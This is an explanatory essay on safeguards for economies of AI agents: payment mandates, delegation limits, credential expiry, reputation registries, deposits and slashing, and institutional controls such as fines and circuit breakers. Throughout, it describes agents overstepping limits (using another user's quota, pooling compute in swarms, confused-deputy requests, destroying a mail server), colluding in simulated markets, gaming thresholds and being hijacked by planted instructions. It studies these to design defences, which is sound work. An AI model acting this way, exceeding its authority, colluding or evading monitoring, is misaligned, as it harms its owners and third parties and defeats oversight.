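In the documentation's example, a mandate lets an agent spend up to $200 on one pair of gold sneakers at one shop within an hour. If a hidden instruction on a web page took control of the agent during that hour, the agent still could not use the mandate to pay a stranger or rent a server. The party checking the mandate treats any condition it does not recognise as failed, which blocks the purchase.

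Mandates therefore directly limit how much money an agent can spend. If the user words them narrowly, they also limit the computing power and accounts it can buy. A mandate as broad as "cloud computing, up to $1,000" would let an agent pay for machines to run copies of itself. Hu and Rong add that a mandate proves only that the user authorised a purchase, and that the agent's reasons for making it may still be wrong.

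An agent with a $200 mandate could spend $597 by signing three $199 carts before hearing back about any of them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids agents to present a second purchase before they receive a rejection of the first. Wallets and payment processors may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to, so the rule depends heavily on the agent's own software. The designers suggest that ordinary code, separate from the language model, should check each mandate before signing it. Whether this works depends on the company that built the agent.

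The arrangement also depends on who signs for the user. In one version, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential that can sign mandates for many different agents. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf. This is simpler, but merchants and wallets must decide whether to trust each company. The company's signing key also becomes a valuable target, because an agent that obtained it could write itself any mandate. The documentation therefore requires providers to keep the key out of the agent's reach.

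### Passing authority down a chain

Agents often give part of a task to other agents, and Zhu and colleagues say it is an open question whether permissions remain valid along the way. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents, though its designers say mandates could support it in principle. Their rule for checking a chain of mandates, which tests the final purchase against every condition in every open mandate in the chain, shows how this might work. An agent can add conditions when it passes authority on, but cannot remove any.

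Suppose Ana authorises her agent to spend $200 by 18:00. The agent passes $80 to a sub-agent, with a deadline of 16:00. The sub-agent then hires a helper and, by mistake or on purpose, writes a more generous permission than it has:

| Permission | Limit as written | Deadline as written | What the holder can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to her agent | $200 | 18:00 | $200 until 18:00 |
| Her agent to the sub-agent | $80 | 16:00 | $80 until 16:00 |
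| The sub-agent to the helper | $100 | 20:00 | $80 until 16:00 |

If L₁, L₂ and so on are the limits written at each step, the limit after k steps is

min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

The helper can't use the extra $20 because the purchase also has to stay within the sub-agent's $80 limit. Likewise, if Ana's agent may read only one folder, no agent further down the chain can use that permission to read another.

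This rule limits each chain but not the total. If Ana's agent gives three sub-agents $80 each, every purchase passes the check because $80 is less than $200, but together they can spend $240. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total of what is spent under Ana's original permission. AP2's budget condition does this for repeated purchases under one mandate. If it also covered sub-agents, the first two could spend $160 and the third would have only $40 left. One wallet could easily keep the total if every payment came from the same card. Tracking total machine time across several companies would be much harder, because none of them sees what the others have provided.

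When copies share one spending limit, copying itself no longer gets an agent more money. A thousand copies of Ana's agent would still have $200 between them. They could do more work at once, but only with resources that need no further permission.

A sub-agent can also try to get around its spending limit by persuading Ana's main agent to buy something for it. If the item costs $150, the purchase is within the main agent's own $200 limit, so every signature is valid. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority on behalf of a less privileged one a *confused deputy*, and Hu and Rong list this among the ways around a constraint. Language models may be especially prone to it, since a well-written request from another agent can look just like part of their assigned task.

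When a sub-agent needs more authority than it has, A2A lets it pause the task and report that it requires authorisation. Ghumare explains that the agent above can then respond, refuse or pass the request further up, until it reaches someone with the authority to decide. The pause does not authorise anything, and a credential granted for one request does not automatically cover later ones. Credentials should also reach the agent from outside the chain, because every agent in the chain could read a password sent along it and might keep it for later. This gives a blocked agent an alternative to breaking the rules, and a similar option made forbidden shortcuts less common in the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

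### Credentials that run out

Hu and Rong point out that an aligned agent may not stay aligned, so others must be able to withdraw their trust quickly. An issuer can do this by *revoking* the agent's credential, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Anyone who deals with the agent then has to look up the credential's current status. An expiry date is simpler, because they need only a clock to check it.

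Shorter-lived credentials reduce how much an agent can spend after someone discovers it is misusing them. Suppose an agent misusing its credential can spend $20 every ten minutes, or $120 an hour, and the issuer cannot revoke the credential but can refuse to renew it. If someone discovers the misuse at a random moment in the life of a 24-hour credential, an average of 12 hours remain, in which the agent can spend another $1,440. With a one-hour credential, the average is half an hour and $60. However, the one-hour credential requires 24 renewals a day instead of one, and honest agents have to stop work if the issuer's system is down when their credentials expire.

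AP2 recommends giving mandates the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish its task. Its documentation also says that the shopping agent should let users manage their active mandates. But if the agent's software has been compromised, a user would want to cancel them somewhere else. The documentation suggests that an external trusted surface could serve this purpose, but leaves it outside the specification.

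Expiry and revocation are the main limits here on *persistence*, a kind of power-seeking in which an agent keeps its access after its task is over. If Ana's agent could reach Ben's account only with a credential that expired on Friday, it could not keep that access for its next job. Short lifetimes also make credentials less worth hoarding, since a spare that expires in an hour is of little use next week. But an agent without valid credentials can still run on any machine that allows it, and can still use services that don't require them.

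Revocation also works only if the issuer learns of the misconduct and is willing to act on it, possibly against a paying customer. In a delegation chain, checkers must look up every link. If Ana cancels her agent's permission at noon and a merchant checks only the sub-agent's permission, the sub-agent can keep buying until 16:00.

### Fifty agents with $200 each

Suppose 50 agents belong to 50 different people, and each may spend up to $200 on cloud computing. Each agent rents $200 worth of machines from the same company, and together they use the $10,000 worth of computing for one job that none of their owners asked for. Every payment is within its limit, goes to a permitted company and carries a valid signature. AP2's budget condition does not prevent this, because it counts what an agent spends under one mandate, and these are 50 separate mandates.

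Stricter checks for larger sums may also miss a large total split into small payments. Hu and Rong propose four levels of scrutiny. Small, reversible payments would need a signed request and perhaps a small deposit, while an action with serious consequences would need much stronger evidence and could go to a human in exceptional cases. A single payment of $10,000 might well trigger the stricter checks, but 50 payments of $200 might all pass as small.

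Narrow mandates, which restrict what an agent can buy, are a better defence than low spending limits. Fifty mandates like the one in AP2's example would let a swarm of agents buy only 50 pairs of sneakers, which would do little to increase its power. General-purpose resources such as computing power are harder to restrict in this way because they can serve almost any goal.

If one person owned all 50 agents, a limit of $1,000 per owner would let them pool only $1,000, however many agents that person added. But agents belonging to ten owners could still pool $10,000, and one person could use false identities to pose as ten owners, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A per-owner limit therefore depends on how well the issuer checks who the owners are.

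The cloud company might notice the pattern, since it receives all 50 payments, but it earns money from each one. Each wallet has data on only its own customers. AP2 is designed so that agents reveal only the conditions relevant to each purchase, which protects users' privacy but makes pooling harder to detect.

Agents can combine permissions as well as money. In the earlier example, one agent could read confidential data and another could reach the internet. No total was exceeded, and a spending limit on either agent would not have prevented the leak. To prevent it, someone would have had to decide in advance that those two permissions must not be combined, and then track the data after the first agent read it.

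Even a company that could see all the payments would find it hard to know which to stop. Fifty students might each tell an agent to put $200 towards a server for a shared project, and their payments would look the same as the swarm's.

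## Safeguards by reputation, deposits and verification

Identity checks and spending limits depend on an issuer or wallet provider that everyone involved accepts. Two agents that meet in an open ecosystem may have no such party in common. Ana's agent could rely on a marketplace to vouch for the statistics service it wants to hire, but then the marketplace's owner decides who may trade, and a good record earned there may not be recognized elsewhere.

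Some designers therefore want to keep the records on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and no single party can rewrite. Strangers could then judge an agent by its past clients' ratings, the money it stands to lose, or technical evidence of what it did. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that shared records are worthwhile only if they lower the total cost of dealing with suppliers, because agents make suppliers cheaper to find and pay but add the expense of checking them.

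### Three registries

ERC-8004 applies this idea to agents. De Rossi and colleagues, who come from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase, divide the records among three registries:

- **Identity:** each agent gets a number and a pointer to a file that lists its name, its services and the kinds of trust it supports. The number is a token that its owner can transfer to somebody else.
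- **Reputation:** clients post scores, with optional labels such as "uptime" and links to longer reviews.
- **Validation:** an agent's owner or operator requests a check of a piece of work from a named validator, which posts a result between 0 and 100.

The blockchain holds only short items, such as numbers, scores, pointers and hashes. A hash is a fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone edits the file, so a reader can use it to detect an altered review but not to recover a deleted one. The files themselves stay on ordinary servers or file-sharing networks, because space on the blockchain is expensive. One participant in the forum where De Rossi and colleagues discussed the draft estimated that three extra fields would double the cost of a feedback record, to about six cents.

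De Rossi and colleagues want the strength of the check to match the value at risk. Client ratings may be enough for ordering a pizza, but for a medical diagnosis, a client could require validators with money at stake to repeat the work, or ask for a cryptographic proof or a signed statement from secure hardware. The standard doesn't define where one level ends and the next begins, so developers and users have to decide.

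The registry for these stronger checks has lagged behind the other two. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no such registry on the main networks they studied up to 13 May 2026. Without it, services can still check agents' work, but their results are not recorded in one place or in a common format.

### What a rating proves

An early version of ERC-8004 let clients rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them. In De Rossi and colleagues' forum discussion, a developer suggested letting agents withdraw this permission, and was told that an agent would then have a reason to withdraw it after every bad review. The deployed version lets anyone except an agent's registered owner and operators rate it, and reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent. A rating therefore proves only that somebody who controls a blockchain address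 paid a transaction fee to submit a number.

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a trustworthy score. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the score at will, each rating must reflect a real transaction, and manipulation must cost more than it earns. They conclude that the deployed registry meets none of these conditions.

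Its built-in summary, for example, is a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating can move the average to any target t if its value is

(n + 1) × t − n × m

An agent with 99 ratings that average 90 would fall to 0 after a single rating of −8,910, and the contract accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸. Capping ratings at 100 prevents this but only makes manipulation slower. For example, an agent with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten perfect ones to reach 90. A median would be harder to manipulate because an attacker would have to supply about half of the ratings to control it.

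De Rossi and colleagues expect users to choose which reviewers to count, and specialist services to compute better scores from the public data, rather than rely on the raw average. Xiong and colleagues answer that such services would still start from ratings unsupported by evidence. They recommend that each rating refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. This would exclude reviewers who never bought anything, though an agent's owner could still pay the agent from a second wallet and then rate it highly.

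### Repeating the work

A validator can check a result by doing the job again. In the first draft by De Rossi and colleagues, the request commits to everything needed for this, including the input and the output, and the validator can be one trusted party, a committee or a service whose members have posted deposits. AgentChain, a project that presented its method in the forum of De Rossi and colleagues, uses deposits as follows:

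1. The client places the payment in escrow, where neither side can spend it.
2. A worker posts a deposit, does the job and publishes the result with a fingerprint of the computation.
3. Anyone watching can dispute the result during a set period.
4. In a dispute, the two sides repeatedly narrow down the part of the computation on which they disagree, until a single step remains. This takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps.
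5. A proof of that one step settles the matter. The loser forfeits its deposit, which is called *slashing*, and the winner collects both deposits and the payment.

Two honest runs of the same AI model may not match exactly, because different machines round numbers differently. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that makes runs repeatable and compares the outputs byte by byte. *TAO* (2025) instead allows for small rounding differences.

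Repeating every job would at least double the computation, so validators usually check a sample. In EigenAI, small random groups repeat some jobs but can't punish anyone, and a larger committee repeats a job when somebody formally disputes its result. A successful check proves only that the promised model gives that output for that input. A validator can repeat Ana's statistical analysis, but that won't show whether her agent had permission to run the original on Ben's account.

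*ERC-8294*, a draft extension to ERC-8004, would replace a single validator with a network of independent ones, because a single validator could take bribes or collude with the agent under review. A majority vote among a few validators is also vulnerable to collusion. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, calculates that the chance of detecting misconduct falls to zero when two of three voters collude.

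### Proofs and secure hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify a computation without repeating it or seeing its private data. It could show that a particular AI model produced the published answer from a particular input, without revealing the model's weights. Nobody has to trust the operator or a validator, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) puts the difference at orders of magnitude for the largest models. In the ERC-8004 forum discussion (De Rossi and colleagues, 2025), one reply called the method infeasible for running AI models at scale, although another participant pointed out that it already worked for smaller ones.

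*Hardware attestation* relies on a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement about which code it is running, and others check the signature. No one has to repeat the job or produce a long proof, but the client has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack. Checking the statement on a blockchain can also be expensive. In the forum discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' ERC-8004, one company wrote that this check could easily exceed a transaction's computing limit and recommended checking statements in batches off the blockchain.

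Both methods could catch an operator that secretly swaps in a cheaper model and stop an agent from claiming to be a version that had passed a safety test. They help much less against a model that seeks power while running exactly as promised. If Ana's agent had used Ben's account from inside a protected processor, the chip would still have signed an accurate statement about the agent's code.

### How large a deposit has to be

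Deposits are supposed to make misconduct unprofitable even if most of it goes undetected. Suppose an agent posts a deposit S, misconduct would gain it G, and there is a chance p that somebody catches it and proves the case. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, cheating is worth G − p × S on average. It does not pay if

p × S > G

With a deposit of 100 and a 0.2 chance of being caught, this deters gains below 20. If the agent also loses the gain when caught, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × S. The same deposit then deters gains below 20/0.8, or 25. The chance of detection matters much more than this difference:

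| Chance of being caught | Largest gain deterred if the agent keeps it | Largest gain deterred if the agent loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.0 |

Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derives both conditions for companies that report on goods in a supply chain, and recommends the stricter one because a fraudster has often been paid by the time anyone can prove the fraud. *EigenAI* uses the more lenient condition. Escrow can justify the lenient condition for ordinary sales. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a draft standard on Ethereum, the client's money stays locked until an evaluator confirms the work, so anyone caught cheating before then is not paid. Power-seeking usually calls for the stricter condition, since an agent can't give back machine time it has used or data it has copied.

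Designers also have to estimate p. TAO adds the chance of a random audit to the chance of a voluntary challenge, so audits of 5% and challenges of 15% give roughly the 0.2 in the example. Some misconduct is harder to detect. *AgentCity* estimates that the chance of catching an agent that manipulates timing ranges from almost zero to over 0.9, depending on the level of checking. A deposit of 100 would deter almost nothing at the low end of that range, but would deter manipulation that gains up to 90 at the high end. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) therefore designs for the kind of cheating that is most tempting relative to how visible it is.

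### Cheating more than once

The calculation so far covers one decision, but an agent may do thousands of jobs against the same deposit. Shang and colleagues show that this can make cheating profitable in systems that confiscate only part of the deposit each time.

Suppose a service takes half of an agent's remaining deposit each time it catches the agent cheating. With a deposit of 100 and a 0.2 chance of detection, the first offence costs 0.2 × 50, or 10, on average, which is just enough to deter an agent that would gain 10 by cheating. After the agent is caught once, its deposit is 50 and the next offence costs only 5 on average. The gain is still 10, so the penalty has made further cheating more attractive.

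Let δ be the chance that the agent is still in business the next day, and α the share of the deposit it loses when caught. Shang and colleagues prove that honesty can be the best policy only if

p × α × S ≥ G × (1 + δ × p × α/(1 − δ))

If the agent makes one decision a day and δ is 0.95, the bracketed term is 2.9, so the deposit has to be at least 290 instead of 100. Services can also expel agents whose deposits run low. Shang and colleagues find that expulsion barely helps at the checking rates they take from deployed systems, because most providers would leave for other reasons before being caught often enough to be expelled.

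The model was applied to three services that run AI models for clients, including EigenAI. All three passed the test for a single decision, but a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper AI model could still raise its profit by 1.5% to 8%. These figures are calculated from estimated costs and penalties, and nobody observed the providers cheating.

Taking the whole deposit at the first offence would close the gap, but audits can be wrong. If an audit wrongly condemns honest work 1% of the time, an honest provider has about a 40% chance of losing its deposit within 50 audits. Shang and colleagues prefer to audit suspicious providers more often, punish those with bad records more heavily, and keep deposits at risk for some time after a provider asks to withdraw. In simulations, this reduced the profit from cheating by 31 to 54%. A provider could still avoid the extra audits by substituting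 a model that looked the same on every warning sign.

### Whose loss, whose fault, whose name

The inequality assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat cares about losing the deposit. If Ana posts the deposit, she has a reason to choose her agent carefully and limit its permissions. This may be the deposit's most useful effect. But the deposit does not deter an agent whose only goal is to finish by Friday, and an agent that takes over someone else's funded account risks nothing of its own.

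Someone must be able to define the misconduct and prove who committed it. Cochinescu's system takes a deposit automatically only when the evidence identifies the culprit, such as when one party signs two contradictory statements. Suppose Ana's agent signs a statement that it used only her quota, and the cluster signs a log showing that it used Ben's. The contradiction alone does not show which of them is wrong, so Cochinescu would send the case to human adjudication. Blaming whoever signed later would punish honest parties that contradict an earlier lie. An agent that tells the same lie every time creates no contradiction and goes unpunished.

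Some forms of power-seeking break no rule that a contract could enforce. When the laboratory's agents reserved half of the cluster and left it idle, each reservation was valid. A rule against "excessive" reservations would need a numerical limit, and an agent could stay just below it.

Watching for misconduct also takes work. Cochinescu notes that only the first person to report a contradiction is rewarded, so everyone has a reason to leave the checking to others. A participant in De Rossi and colleagues' ERC-8004 forum proposed a registry of incidents in which accuser and accused would each post a bond, and an arbitrator would award both bonds to the winner. Another participant replied that bad ratings and failed validations already cover such cases.

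Finally, an offender must not be able to return under a new identity for free. RNWY's *What Is an ERC-8004 Sybil Attack?* traces this problem to a 2002 result by the computer scientist John Douceur, who showed that one party can always pose as many in a system with no trusted central authority. Deposits help because each identity needs its own. If the deposit were 100, a hundred false identities would tie up 10,000. Ratings alone are a weaker deterrent, since an agent with a terrible record can register again as a newcomer.

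A registration fee would make it more expensive for an agent to escape a bad record by taking a new identity. One early implementation of ERC-8004 charged 0.005 ether, Ethereum's currency, but its developers dropped the fee after a critic objected that its real cost would vary with the market and that people would set up rival registries to avoid it. Shang and colleagues instead treat every newcomer as somewhat suspect, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because of the offenders among them. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would combine an agent's ratings across all blockchains into one score. This would make it harder to leave a bad record behind on one chain, although the agent could still abandon the identity.

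Xiong and colleagues propose grouping reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source and limiting each group's influence. This tracing relies on public records, but *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* warns that a public record of who deals with whom can reveal a trading firm's strategy. It proposes zero-knowledge proofs that let an agent show that its score is high enough without revealing the dealings behind it.

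### Deposits and ratings as things to hoard

If agents tend to seek whatever helps with almost any goal, deposits and ratings may give them reasons to seek money and a good record. Cochinescu sets each party's deposit in proportion to the largest transaction it may report, multiplied by a risk factor based on its history. Suppose the deposit is twice the transaction for a party with a clean record and four times for a newcomer. A deposit of 1,000 then supports transactions of up to 500 for the party with a clean record and 250 for the newcomer. A party can therefore qualify for larger transactions by depositing more money or improving its record. Shang and colleagues' proposed system also rewards a clean record with fewer audits and lighter penalties.

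A good reputation can strengthen deterrence, at least for a while. If a reputation brings an agent an extra 2 a day, and the agent has a 95% chance of continuing each day, the reputation's future value is 2 × 0.95/0.05, or 38. If the agent would lose both this and a deposit of 100 when caught, the largest gain deterred rises from 20 to about 28. But if clients respond to the reputation by trusting the agent with something worth 50, it has more reason to cheat than when nobody knew it. A patient agent could behave well in order to gain that trust and then exploit it. It might not need patience, because ERC-8004 attaches ratings to a transferable identity, so a buyer of the identity would also acquire the ratings.

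Deposits are more worrying when they also buy power over other agents. In EigenAI, members with more money at stake are more likely to serve on the committee that judges a dispute, and a verdict needs a large majority, such as two-thirds. If a committee of three were drawn independently in proportion to stake, an owner with 20% of the stake would hold at least two seats 10% of the time, and an owner with 40% would do so 35% of the time. Doubling the stake would therefore more than triple the chance of holding those seats, which is a strong reason to keep accumulating. If the owner with 40% used those seats to acquit its own agents every time, their chance of being punished would fall from 0.2 to 0.13, and a deposit of 100 would deter only misconduct worth less than 13.

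Two of the designers' choices weaken the objection, though they were made for other reasons. ERC-8004 requires no deposit, so an agent that takes small jobs does not need to build up capital. When a critic in the forum discussion of De Rossi and colleagues complained that the standard lacked economic weight, a reply argued that a simple bond secures little without a way to verify work and settle disputes, and that users should choose separate deposit schemes to suit their needs. The standard also has no official overall score, so an agent that impresses one rating service gains no general authority. Neither choice helps much with large jobs, where clients are likely to demand deposits and good ratings anyway.

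Money in a deposit also gives an agent less power than money in a wallet, because the agent cannot spend it on computing while it is locked up, and other people can see it and take it away. Shang and colleagues calculate that their rules would let existing services require deposits 10 to 20% smaller for the same security, which would slightly reduce the pressure to accumulate. Xiong and colleagues recommend capping each person's influence over ratings, which would make hoarding less rewarding, but they also suggest giving more weight to reviewers with larger payments, which would favour those that already have the most.

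The objection is therefore fairly weak against deposits that serve only as security, since an agent that wants money already has plenty of other reasons to want it. It is much stronger when the deposit also buys a vote. Giving each identity one vote would remove the advantage of a larger deposit, but whoever created the most identities could control the committee.

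## The view that protocols need institutions and better-trained agents behind them

A committee that judges disputes between agents is an institution, even if its members are programs and its rules are stored on a blockchain. Somebody has to decide who joins it, what counts as misconduct and who can overrule a bad verdict. Some researchers therefore argue that technical rules on identity, payment and deposits will fail unless institutions make rules, watch for violations and punish them. They usually add that the agents have to be safer too. Most of these proposals are untested, but one experiment found a large difference between enforced rules and rules that were only written down.

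### Separating planning, execution and oversight

When Ana's agent used Ben's quota, it planned the work, submitted the jobs and reported success, and nobody else checked any step. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, calls this concentration of functions a "logic monopoly" and attributes most failures of multi-agent systems to it. Many software frameworks give agents separate roles, such as planner and reviewer, but they assign these roles through written instructions, which a manipulated or misaligned agent can ignore.

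Ruan proposes to divide the work as constitutions divide the work of government:

- **Legislation:** agents split a job into tasks and write the terms into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. The terms state who may do each task, what it may cost and what the penalties are.
- **Execution:** ordinary software and worker agents do the tasks on secure hardware. The agents that planned the job take no part.
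- **Adjudication:** people oversee the checking of results and can stop the work.

In Ana's case, the contract would allow jobs only under her account, and the software would reject a job sent under Ben's. The next task could not start until the hardware had signed a fingerprint of the last result and a separate auditing agent had countersigned it. This works only if the cluster accepts jobs by no other route.

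Ruan illustrates the design with a bank that settles €47.3 million in 847 cross-border payments. A corrupted sanctions list gives 47 records the wrong status. The monitoring software detects that one agent is clearing 94% of a group of orders instead of its usual 89.2%, and freezes that part of the work within 11 seconds. These figures come from a design exercise, not measurements, and they make detection look easier than it would be. If the monitor had data on only the 47 affected orders, a rate that high would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Ruan also has an interest in the outcome, because Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, whose token the proposed economy would use.

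A companion paper, *AgentCity*, plans a proper test. In the main experiment, 200 agents will share a pool of resources for 200 rounds. The researchers will run four versions ten times each: no rules, rules in the agents' instructions, rules in smart contracts, and contracts combined with financial incentives and simulated human judges. Halfway through, they will add 15 hostile agents, five of which will vote as a bloc by submitting identical votes. The researchers acknowledge that this is the easiest kind of collusion to detect. The plan does not yet specify the main AI model.

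### Fines against written rules in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* reports results from an experiment that builds on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which AI agents running rival firms divided a market between them without being told to. Two firms make the same two products, and each can make one of them more cheaply than its rival. In every round, the agents choose how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The agents are told to maximise long-run profit. They can't talk to each other, but they see past output, prices and profits.

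Two firms can earn more by dividing the market than by competing in it. In the sample instructions, a firm's two products cost 40 and 50 per unit to make, and each product's price is 100 minus its total output. If the rival's costs are reversed and the firms compete, each sells 23.3 units of its cheaper product and 13.3 of the other, the price is 63.3, and each firm earns 722 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to 70 and each earns 900. Either firm could briefly earn 1,000 by also selling ten units of its rival's product, so the arrangement lasts only while neither does this.

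The researchers compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash competed against copies of themselves and against one another. One version had no rules. In another, each agent's instructions prohibited collusion and market division and warned that somebody might be monitoring.

In the third version, a simple program checked every round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A second program then issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Each firm saw its current status and could regain good standing by diversifying its output.

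| | No rules | Written rule only | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Sanctions lowered the average collusion score in all six combinations of models. The written rule made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini playing against itself colluded more with the rule than without it (3.60 versus 2.93).

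The researchers apply the same condition to fines that designers apply to deposits. In the example, the gain from colluding is 178 a round. A fine of 35% on a profit of 900 is 315, which deters collusion only if the chance of being fined is above 56%. If the fine is 100% of profit, a 20% chance is enough.

The threat alone was not enough, and the agents kept offending. The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one of these actions.

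The experiment is good evidence that these models respond to penalties on conduct that a program can measure. It is weaker evidence that buyers were better off, because the programs based fines on the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to score collusion. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines accounted for part of that. Firms also learned from the notices every round how they stood and what to change. The researchers never gave them these notices without the fines, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines.

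The researchers acknowledge that agents might also learn to stay just inside the limits. To earn relief from a fine, a firm needed a concentration index of 0.65 or less. With two firms, one can hold 77% of a product's sales and still meet that condition, compared with 64% under competition in the example.

The largest obstacle to using this method elsewhere is that it needs an operator that can see every firm's output and take money from every firm. The owner of a marketplace might have that power, but nobody has it in an open ecosystem.

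### Entry rules and circuit breakers

One answer is to build markets that have such an operator and keep agents inside them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, worry that human-level general intelligence could first appear in a network of specialised agents and that people might not recognise it there. They propose four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They expect each layer to have gaps and hope the gaps will be in different places.

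An agent could enter the market only if its identity were tied to a verified legal owner, and any agents it created would be tied to the same owner. The agent would also need certified resistance to manipulation and a reliable off-switch. The switch would have to stop work the agent had passed to others as well, since stopping Ana's agent achieves little if its sub-agents keep working.

Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues want certificates that let safer agents charge more, though they concede that the risk of a complex task is often hard to estimate in advance.

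Their most distinctive proposal is a *circuit breaker* for the whole market, modelled on the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange during a crash. Software would watch for warning signs such as a jump in transactions, a burst of new tools or one group's acquisition of an unusual share of resources. It would respond in steps:

1. Raise fees or limit the rate of requests for the agents or the part of the market concerned.
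2. If the danger is greater, pause all non-essential activity.
3. Pass the case on for analysis, and resume full operation once somebody has explained the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

A circuit breaker could catch the 50 agents that pool $200 each, if it identified them as one group. It could also misclassify the 50 students as a swarm, but slowing them down for an hour does much less harm than refusing their payments, so a market can act on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse them.

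Tomašev and colleagues also propose barriers between parts of the market, so that an agent that runs code could reach an agent with data access only through a monitored gateway. This addresses the earlier case of two agents that could leak confidential data only by working together.

They expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, so they want hidden triggers that change. *Institutional AI* instead published its whole rulebook, so that agents could see how to comply and outsiders could check each penalty. Secret triggers are harder to game, but also harder to obey or challenge. A market could publish what it prohibits and keep only the exact thresholds secret.

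None of this works if agents can trade elsewhere. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose separating the market from the open internet and from real financial systems, with controlled gates between them. The gates are a weakness because each is a possible way out. The paper accepts that a completely sealed market would be useless and that a crisis in a partly open one could spread to the real economy. Human approval at the gates would help, but a busy market could produce more requests than people can review. The paper describes many of its proposed measures as not yet fully developed.

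### Who answers for the harm

Fines and suspensions have to be imposed on someone. Ruan describes a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which an agent destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret. The owner had given the agent unrestricted access, a developer had trained the model that approved the plan, and another person had talked the agent into drastic action. Shapira and colleagues found that none of them was clearly responsible under current rules. Responsibility is even harder to assign when a task passes through a dozen agents with different owners.

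In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think legal frameworks can set basic constraints on agents in the spirit of existing law. Tomašev and colleagues take company law as their model. The law can hold a firm liable as a single legal person, so a victim need not work out which employee was at fault. A group of agents could have a similar status. This would suit a group that somebody had set up and funded, but it would do little about one that formed by itself, because it would have no registered address and no assets of its own to seize.

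Insurance could cover some of the gap. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers could charge more for riskier agents and refuse those without adequate controls. This would give owners a reason to act before any harm occurred, provided the market admitted only insured agents.

*AgentCity* penalizes the human owner for an agent's conduct, but concedes that an owner willing to lose the money can continue until someone detects the misconduct. Liability works better on careless owners than on those who want their agents to take what belongs to others.

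### Training agents to cooperate

Penalties affect only conduct that somebody can detect, which is one reason to want agents that behave well even when unobserved. Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent to be aligned, in addition to setting market rules. Developers have mostly trained models to respect general human values or follow a particular user's wishes. Tomašev and colleagues expect these methods to need changes for agents that deal mainly with other agents.

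*Institutional AI* suggests using a governed market to train models, but leaves this to future work. A developer could train a model to copy firms that complied, or reward it for its profit minus its penalties. Copying seems safer, because a model rewarded for avoiding penalties may learn to avoid detection.

In Shapira and colleagues' test, one agent refused more than 14 consecutive attempts to plant instructions, and agents warned one another about suspicious requests without being told to. But another agent resisted 12 attempts at manipulation and then gave in. Ruan concludes that trained good behaviour is real but too inconsistent to rely on without enforcement.

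People also do not always want agents to cooperate. The firms in the market experiment did well by not competing on each other's products, at buyers' expense. Training agents to be more accommodating towards one another could make this worse. The training objective would have to include the interests of people outside the deal, which are harder to specify than those of the two agents in it.

One developer's training also cannot improve another developer's agents. A market that tests agents before admitting them could exclude badly trained ones, but an open ecosystem has no point of entry where they could be tested.

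### Official standards

Governments have begun to address these gaps, mostly through guidance and consultation. According to Ruan, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, covering security, testing and the ability of different systems to work together. It requested information on security by 9 March and set a date of 2 April for a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. Singapore had published a framework for AI agents in January, which Ruan calls the first national framework of its kind. Compliance is voluntary, but the framework states that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

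In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. Their advice depends on who is able to act, which varies by governance tier. In open environments, an owner can tightly restrict what its own agent does, which protects the owner but doesn't restrict anyone else's agents. The alternative is *polycentric* governance, in which several bodies make rules and none has authority over the whole.

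Reid and colleagues find some gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, and leave it to governments to judge whether to intervene. They also warn that some oversight methods depend on features of current models that may not last. For example, monitoring would become much harder if agents' messages to one another drifted into a form people could not read.

### Slow, national and hard to apply to strangers

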